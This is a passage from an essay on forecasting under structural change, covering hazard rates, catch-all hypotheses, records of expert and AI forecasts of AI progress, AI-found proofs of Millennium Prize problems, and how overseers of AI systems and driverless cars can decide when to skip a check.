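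The hazard rate gives a value of r for any period ahead. If h is the hazard rate, the chance of at least one change in the next t steps is

r = 1 − (1 − h)^t

With an average of 250 trading days between changes, the probability of a change, r, is 0.4% for tomorrow and 63% for the next 250 days. Because the hazard rate is constant, a long quiet period does not make a change less likely. In a Gaussian process, by contrast, the fitted length scale can grow as a smooth record gets longer.

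Rare changes are harder to handle. *Predictive change point detection for heterogeneous data* (2023) notes that future values are difficult to predict accurately when hazard rates are very small. A short record may contain no changes, so the hazard rate has to come from other series, which brings the difficulties already described. Like adaptive conformal inference, the method can react only after outcomes arrive, so its only protection for a single irreversible decision is the hazard rate chosen in advance.

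### Possibilities nobody has listed

In the factory example, the forecaster knows that a change would mean a different accident rate. A kind of change that nobody has thought of is harder to handle. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed adding a catch-all hypothesis, meaning "none of the explanations listed so far", but advised against giving it a numerical probability.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, develop this idea into what they call open-minded Bayesianism. In their main example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and 20% if it does not. All five tests are positive. The chance of this is 1 in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and 1 in 3,125 for a careless one, so if she began with even odds,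 she should now think the kitchen is more than three million times as likely to be careless as careful.

But five positive tests are very surprising even for a careless kitchen. The inspector therefore considers a new explanation, that her test strips are contaminated and always give a positive result. If she thought contamination was as likely as a careless kitchen before the tests, it is now 3,125 times as likely. Even if she had thought it a thousand times less likely, it would now be about three times as likely.

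Standard Bayesian updating has no way to add this explanation, because a hypothesis outside the original list has zero probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn instead give the catch-all an unspecified probability τ and multiply the probabilities of the listed hypotheses by 1 − τ. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, it gets part of τ. The inspector then works out how likely the old evidence was under it. The ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities stay the same, so she can compare careful and careless kitchens as before.

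The philosopher John Earman worried that each new theory would start with a lower probability than the last. If the catch-all started at 10% and every new theory took half of it, the tenth would start at about 0.01%. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by never giving τ a value. As a result, the inspector can use their method only to work out what to believe supposing that the true explanation is on her current list. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) points out that their proposal also loses a guarantee of ordinary Bayesian updating, which under standard conditions eventually converges on the true hypothesis. The paper offers a different version that keeps a form of this guarantee.

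A forecaster who has to make a decision needs at least a range. Suppose the catch-all has a probability of 5%, and the chance of harm is 0.1% if one of the listed explanations is true. If the forecaster does not estimate q, the chance of harm under the catch-all, the total chance of harm could be from 0.095% to 5.1%. Setting q at 20% narrows this to 1.1%, but the extra precision comes entirely from that choice.

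The food inspector example also shows when to pay more attention to the catch-all. One of her two hypotheses explained the results far better than the other, but both explained them badly. If she had compared only those two, she would have been almost certain that the kitchen was careless. A forecaster should therefore also check how likely the evidence was under the best explanation on the list.

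### The dispute over "this time is different"

Critics of two-part estimates object that anyone can claim "this time is different" and then justify any number. They are right about the arithmetic, since someone who starts from an interpolated 0.1% and wants about 10% can set r at 25% and q at 40%. In debates about AI, critics add that someone can dismiss any historical comparison by imagining a future system powerful enough to make it irrelevant. If that person never counts the behaviour of present systems as evidence against this possibility, no observation can lower r.

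The opposing argument is that AI is already changing the processes that produced familiar base rates. Records of how long software projects take, or how many people a new company needs, mostly describe people working without AI agents. AI systems can also do some of people's intellectual work for them, which electricity and television did not do, so the history of earlier inventions may be a poor guide to how much of this work AI will take over.

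Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a change in the pace of AI progress by fitting several curves to earlier results and checking how well each predicted later ones. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two separate lines fitted these three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, which allows models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, a single line fitted best. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of earlier data for that measure, and that the other three are concentrated in programming and mathematics.

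Other results are mixed too. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' judgment about experiments with human experts' judgment, found a clear change of pace in December 2025 on one measure. On another, the most likely date was the same, but the change was not statistically significant. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) looked for a change in publishing trends after 2022 in five disciplines. It had only eleven annual figures for each discipline and used a strict threshold for significance, so it could easily have missed a modest change.

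A forecaster can err by staying too close to a trend or by expecting the wrong kind of break. In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence gave a median forecast that by the end of the year the best AI system would complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. This was slightly above the long-run trend. The blog's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), published the following month, raised the forecast to over 100 hours after a new model reached about 12. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), also published that February, fitted S-shaped curves to similar data and predicted a plateau in the near future. Epoch AI's results two months later instead showed faster progress on this measure.

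The evidence therefore supports a higher r for some AI trends, particularly in programming and mathematics, but not for every base rate that AI might affect. Beck's test is whether the underlying conditions have changed dramatically, and the advice is to keep the base rate when in doubt. Someone who departs from it should be able to name the condition that changed and the outcomes that would count against the claim.

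Forecasters can also compute a Brier score for r if they state it in advance for many trends, with a fixed period and a fixed definition of a break. Suppose one forecaster always says 5% and another always says 1%. If the true rate is 1%, about 100 independent forecasts would usually be enough to show that the second is better. If it is 5%, showing that the first is better would take nearly 500. A bolder claim, such as 30%, is easier to test. About 12 forecasts are enough to decide between 30% and 5% if the true rate is 5%, and about 54 if it is 30%.

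These numbers hold only if the trends break independently, and often they don't. The three measures that sped up in Epoch AI's analysis probably did so for the same reason, so they count as little more than one test. A fair test of r would need trends from many fields and several decades.

Scoring r does not determine q. When the outcome is common, such as a recession or a project running late, q can be estimated from what happened after past breaks. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there are no past outcomes to use. In the example with r at 5%, raising q from 20% to 40% nearly doubles the answer, from 1.1% to 2.1%, and no record of correctly predicted breaks would show which value of q is right.

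## How forecasts by people and by AI systems have turned out

In 2022, 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered 172 questions about threats to humanity such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some participants were experts on one of these subjects, and the others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those outcomes with the forecasts.

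### AI and green technology in the 2022 tournament

Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the results that AI systems later achieved. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025.

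| AI result that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Better language models raised all four scores, so the table is evidence of little more than one mistake, about the overall pace of AI progress. Treating the four results as independent would therefore overstate the forecasters' error. It would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 using the experts'.

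Both groups made the opposite mistake on green technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

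The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology. Their forecasts were closer on AI and further off on green technology. Experts may simply tend to be optimistic about their own subjects, and in AI that optimism turned out to be justified. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians were only slightly better than the no-change rule and did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not occur, or quantities that change slowly.

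A forecast of "no change" would have been badly wrong on the four AI questions, but they were only four of 38. A forecaster can therefore have a good average score and still be very wrong whenever something new happens. The correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and views of the long-run risks were all close to zero, so these results give little help in choosing between people who think extinction is fairly likely and people who think it is very unlikely.

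### Forecasts of AI progress in 2025

People who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The respondents, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter, were not typical. Half expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030.

Some respondents also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. The last column of the table shows how many of those ranges did.

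| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems, where 1 is the level of a human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple office tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
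| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

(The starting scores for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had just announced. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review, so the 86% may refer to the lower figure.)

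Respondents' forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified, a software test, and for public concern. Some argued that scores on the test would climb because scores usually rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-shaped curve, and because companies were training their models to do well on it. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and is puzzled that scores did not get closer to 90%. The few respondents who expected public concern above 5% thought that job losses and worries about safety would raise it.

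The median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate overall, but it was about 30% too low among forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3 and about 10% too high among those made afterwards. The new model had raised the best score from 2% to about 25% in a single step. The reviewer for Epoch AI also forecast too high in May 2025, expecting a score clearly above 50%. Forecasters who have just underestimated a jump seem likely to expect another.

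Across the seven questions, the ranges contained the result 77% of the time on average, close to the intended 80%. This is far better than the ranges Kahneman and Tversky studied, but these questions were easier in one respect, because a record score on a benchmark cannot fall and most benchmarks have a maximum. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, forecasters knew the answer had to lie between 72% and 100%.

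The ranges did worst on revenue, which has no maximum. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. The three companies' combined revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion a year. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, as it had before, but it grew 4.8-fold, to $30.4 billion. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion. The similarity-weighted method has the same weakness when forecasters apply it to growth rates.

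The survey also asked about the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its models. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the level for computer security would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance of the same rise for a model's ability to act autonomously. Both happened. They gave only a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, and that happened too.

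A model could meet OpenAI's criteria for the high level in that area either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by helping someone with basic training create a known one. Many respondents reasonably argued that the first would be hard, but they gave too little weight to the second, which Epoch AI thinks a model met. Considering only the hardest version of an outcome makes the outcome seem less likely than it is.

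### A forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems

Famous unsolved problems in mathematics are a clearer case of forecasters relying on an old record. Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles recount in *The Millennium Prize Problems* that the Clay Mathematics Institute announced a $7 million fund on 24 May 2000 for solutions to seven of them. By the summer of 2025, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture, which is about three-dimensional shapes.

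Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The panel has 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations who make forecasts about AI every month (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). It also includes superforecasters.

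LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10%, 20% and 60%. Superforecasters and members of the public gave similar answers. But individual experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter gave 50% or more and another quarter gave 10% or less.

Experts with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems and might need another year or year and a half. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. These experts also cited AI's progress on mathematics benchmarks. Experts with low forecasts replied that a gifted student solves an olympiad problem in an afternoon using known techniques, whereas a Millennium Prize Problem can take up a whole career. One of them quoted the Clay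 Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

Many of the people with low forecasts also cited the record of one solution in 25 years. Those with high forecasts mostly ignored the record or argued that AI had made it irrelevant.

#### What the record implied

One way to estimate the annual chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem is to divide the number solved by the total years the problems stayed open. Between May 2000 and September 2025, six problems stayed open for about 25.3 years each, or 152 problem-years in total. The Poincaré conjecture adds about three, because Grigori Perelman posted his proof in 2002 and 2003. One solution in 155 problem-years is close to the rate of 1/170 a year that Davidson used for notable conjectures.

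By the end of 2030, the six open problems would add about 31.8 problem-years. The expected number of solutions in that time is 31.8/155 = 0.205, so if solutions arrive independently at a constant rate,

chance of at least one solution = 1 − e^(−0.205) = 18.5%

The same calculation for the other two dates gives the last column below. The table also includes forecasts by Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on the panel. He explained his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

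| By the end of | Median expert | Dan Mayland | Old rate continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 2% | 8.5% |
| 2030 | 20% | 40% | 18.5% |
| 2040 | 60% | 80% | 45% |

The median expert's forecasts were close to the old rate up to 2030 and well above it only for 2040. This does not show that the experts calculated a rate. The two columns also measure slightly different things, because the old rate covers solutions by anyone, while the panel's question required a large contribution from AI. An expert who expected mathematicians to continue at the old pace, mostly without AI, should have forecast less than 18.5%.

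A single solution also gives only a rough estimate of the rate. Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule allows for this uncertainty. It gives 17% for 2030 without the imaginary extra event it adds, and 31% with it.

The starting date matters more. Mayland objected that the problems are much older than the prize, about 100 years old on average by his estimate. One solution in 700 problem-years (seven problems over 100 years) implies only a 4.4% chance of another by the end of 2030. But the Clay Institute chose problems that were still open in 2000, so none of them could have been solved before then. Fermat's Last Theorem, another famous old problem, could not be on the list because Andrew Wiles had proved it in the 1990s. Counting the earlier years therefore makes the estimated rate too low.

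Mayland did not rely on either rate. Hassabis's remark influenced his forecast most, so he had to judge how seriously to take a company's chief executive. He also thought powerful AI was fairly likely by 2040, and he suspected that problems people find extremely hard might be easier for a machine. He started from a low prior and moved far from it because of evidence specific to the question.

#### The two-year rule

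The panel's question counted a problem as solved only if the Clay Mathematics Institute recognised the solution. Under the institute's rules (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2022), a solution must be published in an approved outlet, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it before a prize can be awarded. This process took more than seven years for the Poincaré conjecture.

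The rule lowered some of the forecasts because a solution had to be published two years before a deadline to count. For the 2030 deadline, that meant publication by the end of 2028. At the old rate, the chance of this was 12%, compared with 18.5% for publication by the end of 2030. For the 2027 deadline, a solution had to be published by the end of 2025, only months after the survey, so Mayland gave 2% for 2027 although he expected rapid progress.

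At least half of the experts gave 10% or more for 2027, so they cannot all have applied the rule strictly. Mayland pointed out that when a question is loosely worded, 100 people may forecast 100 different questions. The median of 20% for 2030 therefore probably mixes forecasts of when AI would find a proof with forecasts of when a committee would accept one. Nobody knows how much higher the median would have been without the rule.

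#### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the proof shows how smooth fluid motion can break down in a finite time. Whether this could happen had been an open question for roughly 90 years. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the company's mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents in the work. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

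The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems on 1 September, after rumours that somebody had solved two of them. The agents worked for about 88 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI. The hypothesis concerns a function closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed, and the Clay Institute calls it the most classical problem on its list. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it, and several independent programs had checked it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that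 the statement and the proof are correct.

Hassabis's remark was a useful clue. He named a period ending in July 2026, and the Navier–Stokes proof came from a different company two months later. But this is only one remark, and executives make many that turn out to be wrong.

The panel's question is still unresolved. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) called the problem "apparently" settled and the evaluation process "deliberately unhurried". The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, says the Riemann proof has enormous historic significance but adds that mathematicians still have to understand it. Even if OpenAI's own website counted as an approved outlet, the two-year wait could not end before September 2028.

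The forecasts for 2027 will therefore almost certainly resolve as "no", more than a year after AI solved two of the problems. The median expert's 10% will get a Brier score of 0.01 and Mayland's 2% will get 0.0004, both excellent. Anyone who later reads only the scores will conclude that low forecasts were right, which is true in one sense, but only because of the prize rules.

People could also argue about credit. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said that he and Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, and that OpenAI started only after hearing about their work. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had seen none of that work before its release. When AI assists, the panel's criteria require five specialists to agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

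#### What the outcome says about the forecasts

A single outcome can't refute the median forecast, since events with a 20% chance still happen one time in five. If the question for 2030 resolves as "yes", that would be weak evidence that Mayland is a better forecaster than the median expert, because his 40% forecast made that outcome twice as likely as the expert's 20% did. The most optimistic quarter of the experts gave "yes" at least five times the probability that the least optimistic quarter did, so the same outcome would be stronger evidence in favour of the optimists, but still far from conclusive.

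The two proofs are much stronger evidence against the assumption that the old rate still applied. In the 15 months after the survey, the six open problems added 7.5 problem-years, so the expected number of solutions at the old rate was 7.5/155, or 0.048. The chance of two or more was about 0.11%. Allowing for uncertainty about the rate, as Sevilla and Erdil's formula does, raises that chance to 0.2% without the imaginary event and 0.6% with it.

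Suppose a forecaster in September 2025 had given a 10% chance that AI had already changed the rate and, if it had, a 30% chance of two solutions within 15 months. After the two proofs, the probability of a changed rate would rise to 97%. If the initial estimate had been only 1%, the probability would still rise to 73%. A forecaster who had given such a change no probability would have to attribute the proofs to luck.

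These figures involve some hindsight, because nobody chose "two solutions in 15 months" as the test beforehand. The two proofs were also not independent, since advances in AI led to both. But the old record left out this kind of common cause, which speeds up work on several problems at once. For the four problems without a complete solution, one solution in 155 problem-years is no longer a sensible starting point, and two in 15 months is too short a record to replace it.

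### Why early results make forecasters look too cautious

Another of the panel's forecasts soon looked too cautious. In its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Task length means the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than 80% of the increase that experts expected over eight months had come within three weeks.

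The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares participants' views with those they held nine months earlier. It uses a ten-level scale for the importance of a technology, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants moved by no more than one level. These changes are small, though forecasts for 2040 should change less in response to recent news than forecasts for next year.

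Checking a set of long-range forecasts before their target dates turns up mostly underestimates of AI progress, even if the forecasters err equally often in both directions. If experts say that AI will reach a score by 2030 and it does so in 2026, they were clearly too cautious, but if they were too optimistic, nobody can be sure until 2030.

Suppose 100 forecasts each name a score that AI will reach in 2030, and half turn out too low and half too high. If AI has already passed ten of those scores in 2026, all ten will come from the forecasts that were too low. A reader who sees only the settled cases would conclude that every forecast was too cautious. The 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey are less prone to this bias, because most of their questions were checked on a fixed date regardless of the outcome. They are also the exercises that found overestimates.

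At the end of 2024, driverless cars provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips. Mayland assumed that this share would double each year, which gives 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The panel's median expert forecast 7.3% for 2027. Mayland was more optimistic than the experts about mathematics but more pessimistic about driverless taxis, because cars have to be manufactured and each city has its own regulations. We won't know whether the experts were too optimistic until the 2027 figures arrive.

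### How well AI systems forecast

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems can make estimates from neighbouring known cases, and the results depend heavily on the task. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models used the results of neighbouring benchmarks to estimate benchmark results that the researchers had withheld. The estimates correlated with the true results at between 0.91 and 0.98.

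These are high correlations, but the task is close to pure interpolation. Scores on different AI benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. Epoch AI notes this for the five benchmarks in its review and suggests that a single underlying ability may explain it. Someone who knows a model's scores on four of them can therefore make a good guess about the fifth.

A model's estimates can correlate highly with the true scores and still be far off. If the true scores are 20%, 40% and 60% and a model estimates 40%, 60% and 80%, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every estimate is 20 points too high. Correlation shows that a model can put cases in the right order. To judge whether its probabilities are usable, one also needs to know how large its errors are and how often its ranges contain the true value.

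Results on real future events have been worse. KalshiBench (2025) uses questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. Only one of the models tested had a better Brier score than it would have gotten by predicting the base rate for every question.

An overconfident model can score worse than the base rate even if it usually picks the right answer. If 40% of questions resolve as "yes", forecasting 40% every time gives a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is right 70% of the time but always assigns 95% probability to its answer scores 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.27, which is worse. If it gave the same answers with 70% probability, it would score 0.21 and beat the base rate.

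The models in KalshiBench are about a year old, so the result is weak evidence of how the best systems of late 2026 would do. But overconfidence does not automatically disappear as models improve. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all the questions it failed to answer correctly.

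Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). A month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The models ran at different effort settings, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 4% and 59% is large.

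A model that rarely guesses when it doesn't know the answer can still make more errors overall than one that often does. Suppose one model knows 90% of the answers and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, while another knows 40% and guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest. The first gets 5.9% of all questions wrong and the second 6.6%. For someone setting a prior on a novel question, though, the rate of guessing matters more than the total number of errors. The model can't look up the answer to such a question, and if it usually guesses in that situation, it gives its user no warning.

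That test covers facts that somebody already knows. Declining to answer when one remembers nothing is easier than noticing that a confident estimate is based on cases that no longer apply. A model could have a rate near zero on that test and still predict next year's outcomes from last year's rules with complete confidence.

### Separating skill at interpolation from skill at novelty

A simple way to check what a forecasting test measures is to score a mechanical rule on it, such as predicting the base rate, no change or a continuation of the current trend. If the rule scores about as well as the best forecasters, the test mainly rewards knowing what usually happens. By this standard, the 2022 tournament as a whole mostly tested interpolation and the continuation of trends, even though its subject was the risk of unprecedented catastrophe. Its four AI questions did test forecasting in novel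 cases, but four questions are a very small sample.

Questions about the future are not necessarily novel. Next month's inflation figure and the winner of an election are unknown, but there are many earlier inflation figures and elections to compare them with. A model that does well on such questions can find a suitable reference class and weigh recent news, but these skills may not carry over to novel questions. In the engineering benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, settings that did better under the original conditions were hardly any better when the conditions changed sharply.

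*PreScience* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, comes closer to testing novelty. It tests whether AI systems can use the scientific record up to a fixed date to predict what comes next, including who will work together, which earlier work they will build on, what they will contribute and how much attention that contribution will get. Scientists tend to keep working with the same colleagues and citing the same literature, so a model could probably do well on the first two by assuming that little changes. Predicting the contribution is harder, especially when it departs from earlier work.

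Measuring skill at novelty only on questions where a trend broke favours anyone who always predicts a break. Suppose that five of 100 trends break, and that a cautious forecaster gives each trend a 5% chance of breaking while a bold one gives each a 50% chance. On the five that broke, the cautious forecaster has a Brier score of 0.90 and the bold one 0.25, where lower is better. Over all 100, the cautious forecaster scores 0.05 and the bold one still scores 0.25. Similarly, judging people only by the AI questions of the 2022 tournament would reward those who expect fast progress in everything, and judging them only by its green technology questions would reward those who expect slow progress.

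The organisers of a test therefore have to mark the novel questions before anyone knows the answers. They could choose questions where a variable that drives the outcome has moved outside its past range, or where a new tool has begun to do work that only people did before. In September 2025, the question about the Millennium Prize Problems would have met the second criterion, as would many others on which nothing unusual has happened since. Comparing forecasters with the mechanical rules on all the marked questions, including the uneventful ones, would show whether the forecasters can tell when a past pattern will break and when it will continue.

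For AI systems, the events must also happen after training ends, because otherwise the model may have learned the outcomes in training. A model's high probability that the Riemann hypothesis will be proved by 2030 is not evidence of forecasting ability if its training data include the news from November 2026.

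## When overseers can act on an interpolated estimate

Regulators, company safety teams and others who oversee AI systems rarely need a precise probability of failure. They need to know whether it is low enough to go ahead without another check. If p is the probability of failure, L the loss it would cause and C the cost of the check, skipping the check makes sense only when

p × L < C

or, equivalently, when p is below C/L. This assumes that the check would prevent any failure. If it would catch only half of them, the threshold doubles. C includes whatever people lose by waiting, as well as the price of the check.

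### One estimate, two sizes of loss

Suppose an AI agent has changed the settings on a company's servers 300 times without a failure, and a human review of the next change would cost $100. Laplace's rule gives a 1/302, or 0.33%, chance of failure. If a failure would cost $5,000 to repair, the expected loss is $17, so the company can skip the review. The review would be worth $100 only if the chance of failure were above 2%, and an agent that failed 2% of the time would have had only a 0.2% chance of 300 successes in a row.

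If a failure would cost $5 million, the threshold falls to 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000. The expected loss is now about $16,600, so the company should pay for the review. It should do so even if a manager thinks Laplace's rule is too pessimistic about such a reliable agent, because it would take about 150,000 changes without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 50,000.

Even that record would not be enough, because a software update could make the old cases irrelevant. If the chance of this is 0.1%, and the chance of failure would then be 10%, the two-part estimate rises by 0.01 percentage points. That increase is negligible compared with a threshold of 2%, but it is five times a threshold of 0.002%. So when the possible loss is very large, the decision depends mostly on the chance that the neighbouring cases no longer apply.

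### Deciding by comparison with an earlier decision

Sometimes an overseer cannot put a number on the probability or the loss. *Interpolating decisions* (Cohen and Sober, 2023) describes how to decide anyway, by comparing the problem with one already solved. In its example, you weighed the risks of a cholesterol drug, A, and decided to take it. A year later your doctor offers you a flu vaccine, B, and says it is more likely to be safe than A was, with greater benefits and lower costs. If it was rational to take A, it is rational to take B, even if you know none of the figures for B.

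A drug is worth taking when

p / (1 − p) > c / b

where p is the probability that it is safe, b is the benefit if it is and c is the harm if it is not. If the harm would be four times as large as the benefit, for example, p has to be above 80%. If B is at least as likely to be safe as A, and its ratio of harm to benefit is no higher, then B must pass the test whenever A does. The same reasoning works for checks. If an overseer was right to skip a check before, skipping it now is also right, provided that failure is no more likely and the loss is no larger relative to the cost of checking.

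Unlike the similarity-weighted formula, this argument does not require the two problems to be alike. Cohen and Sober show that a decision to watch a film could support a decision to take a pill, if we are willing to compare their ratios of cost to benefit. They also connect the argument to the widely accepted rule of preferring the action with the higher expected value under every probability consistent with the evidence.

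For AI systems, the argument is sound but often inconclusive. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes but have access to more money or more sensitive systems, so failure is less likely but would do more harm. The overseer then needs numerical estimates to weigh the lower likelihood against the greater harm. The argument also requires the overseer to know that failure is no more likely than before, which is uncertain when a system is new.

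The earlier decision must also have been rational, and a good outcome does not prove that it was. For example, arriving home safely after driving drunk does not justify doing it again.

Small errors can build up when overseers use the argument repeatedly. Suppose a company approves ten successors to an original model, each because it seems at least as safe as the one before. If each is really 30% more likely to fail than the last, the tenth successor is almost 14 times as likely to fail as the original. Comparing every new model with the original, which was analysed properly, would make this drift easier to notice.

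### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Driverless cars have an unusually good set of neighbouring cases. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They were in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, or 55 fewer than expected.

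This record supports interpolation to the streets of a similar city. Waymo's rates in its five main cities range from 0.52 to 0.86 injury crashes per million miles. The earlier formula for a new group gives a range of about 0.2 to 1.2 for a sixth city. Even 1.2 is below the lowest of the five human benchmarks, 1.95 in Phoenix. The range would be less reliable for Minneapolis, because none of the five cities (Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta) has long, snowy winters.

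Independent results also favour Waymo, though by different amounts. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the reduction was smallest in San Francisco, at 35%, whereas Waymo's own figures for injury crashes show the largest reduction there, at 90%. The size of the reduction depends on which crashes are counted and which human benchmark is used, but both comparisons favour Waymo in every city they share.

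On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and that another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break. Similar incidents had occurred in May, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said they had recurred despite restrictions and corrective action. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo told Newsweek the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. The company also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

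The ban is consistent with the crash record. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and a crash count omits cars that drive into a closure without hitting anything. A dangerous situation can also be too rare to change an average much. If one mile in 10,000 passed an active closure, and the cars had injury crashes there at 100 times their usual rate, their overall rate would rise by only about 1%, even though the road workers would be in real danger.

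To find out whether the gap matters, an overseer should measure how often the cars enter a closure when they meet one. Such entries are much more common than injuries, so they can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. The recurrence after May was strong evidence that Waymo had not fixed the cause. The regulator sensibly restricted freeway driving and left the cars on city streets, which the record covers. Restrictions also have a downside, since some passengers will travel with human drivers instead, but Waymo's 82% figure does not measure that downside on freeways.

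### A laboratory trial with last year's models

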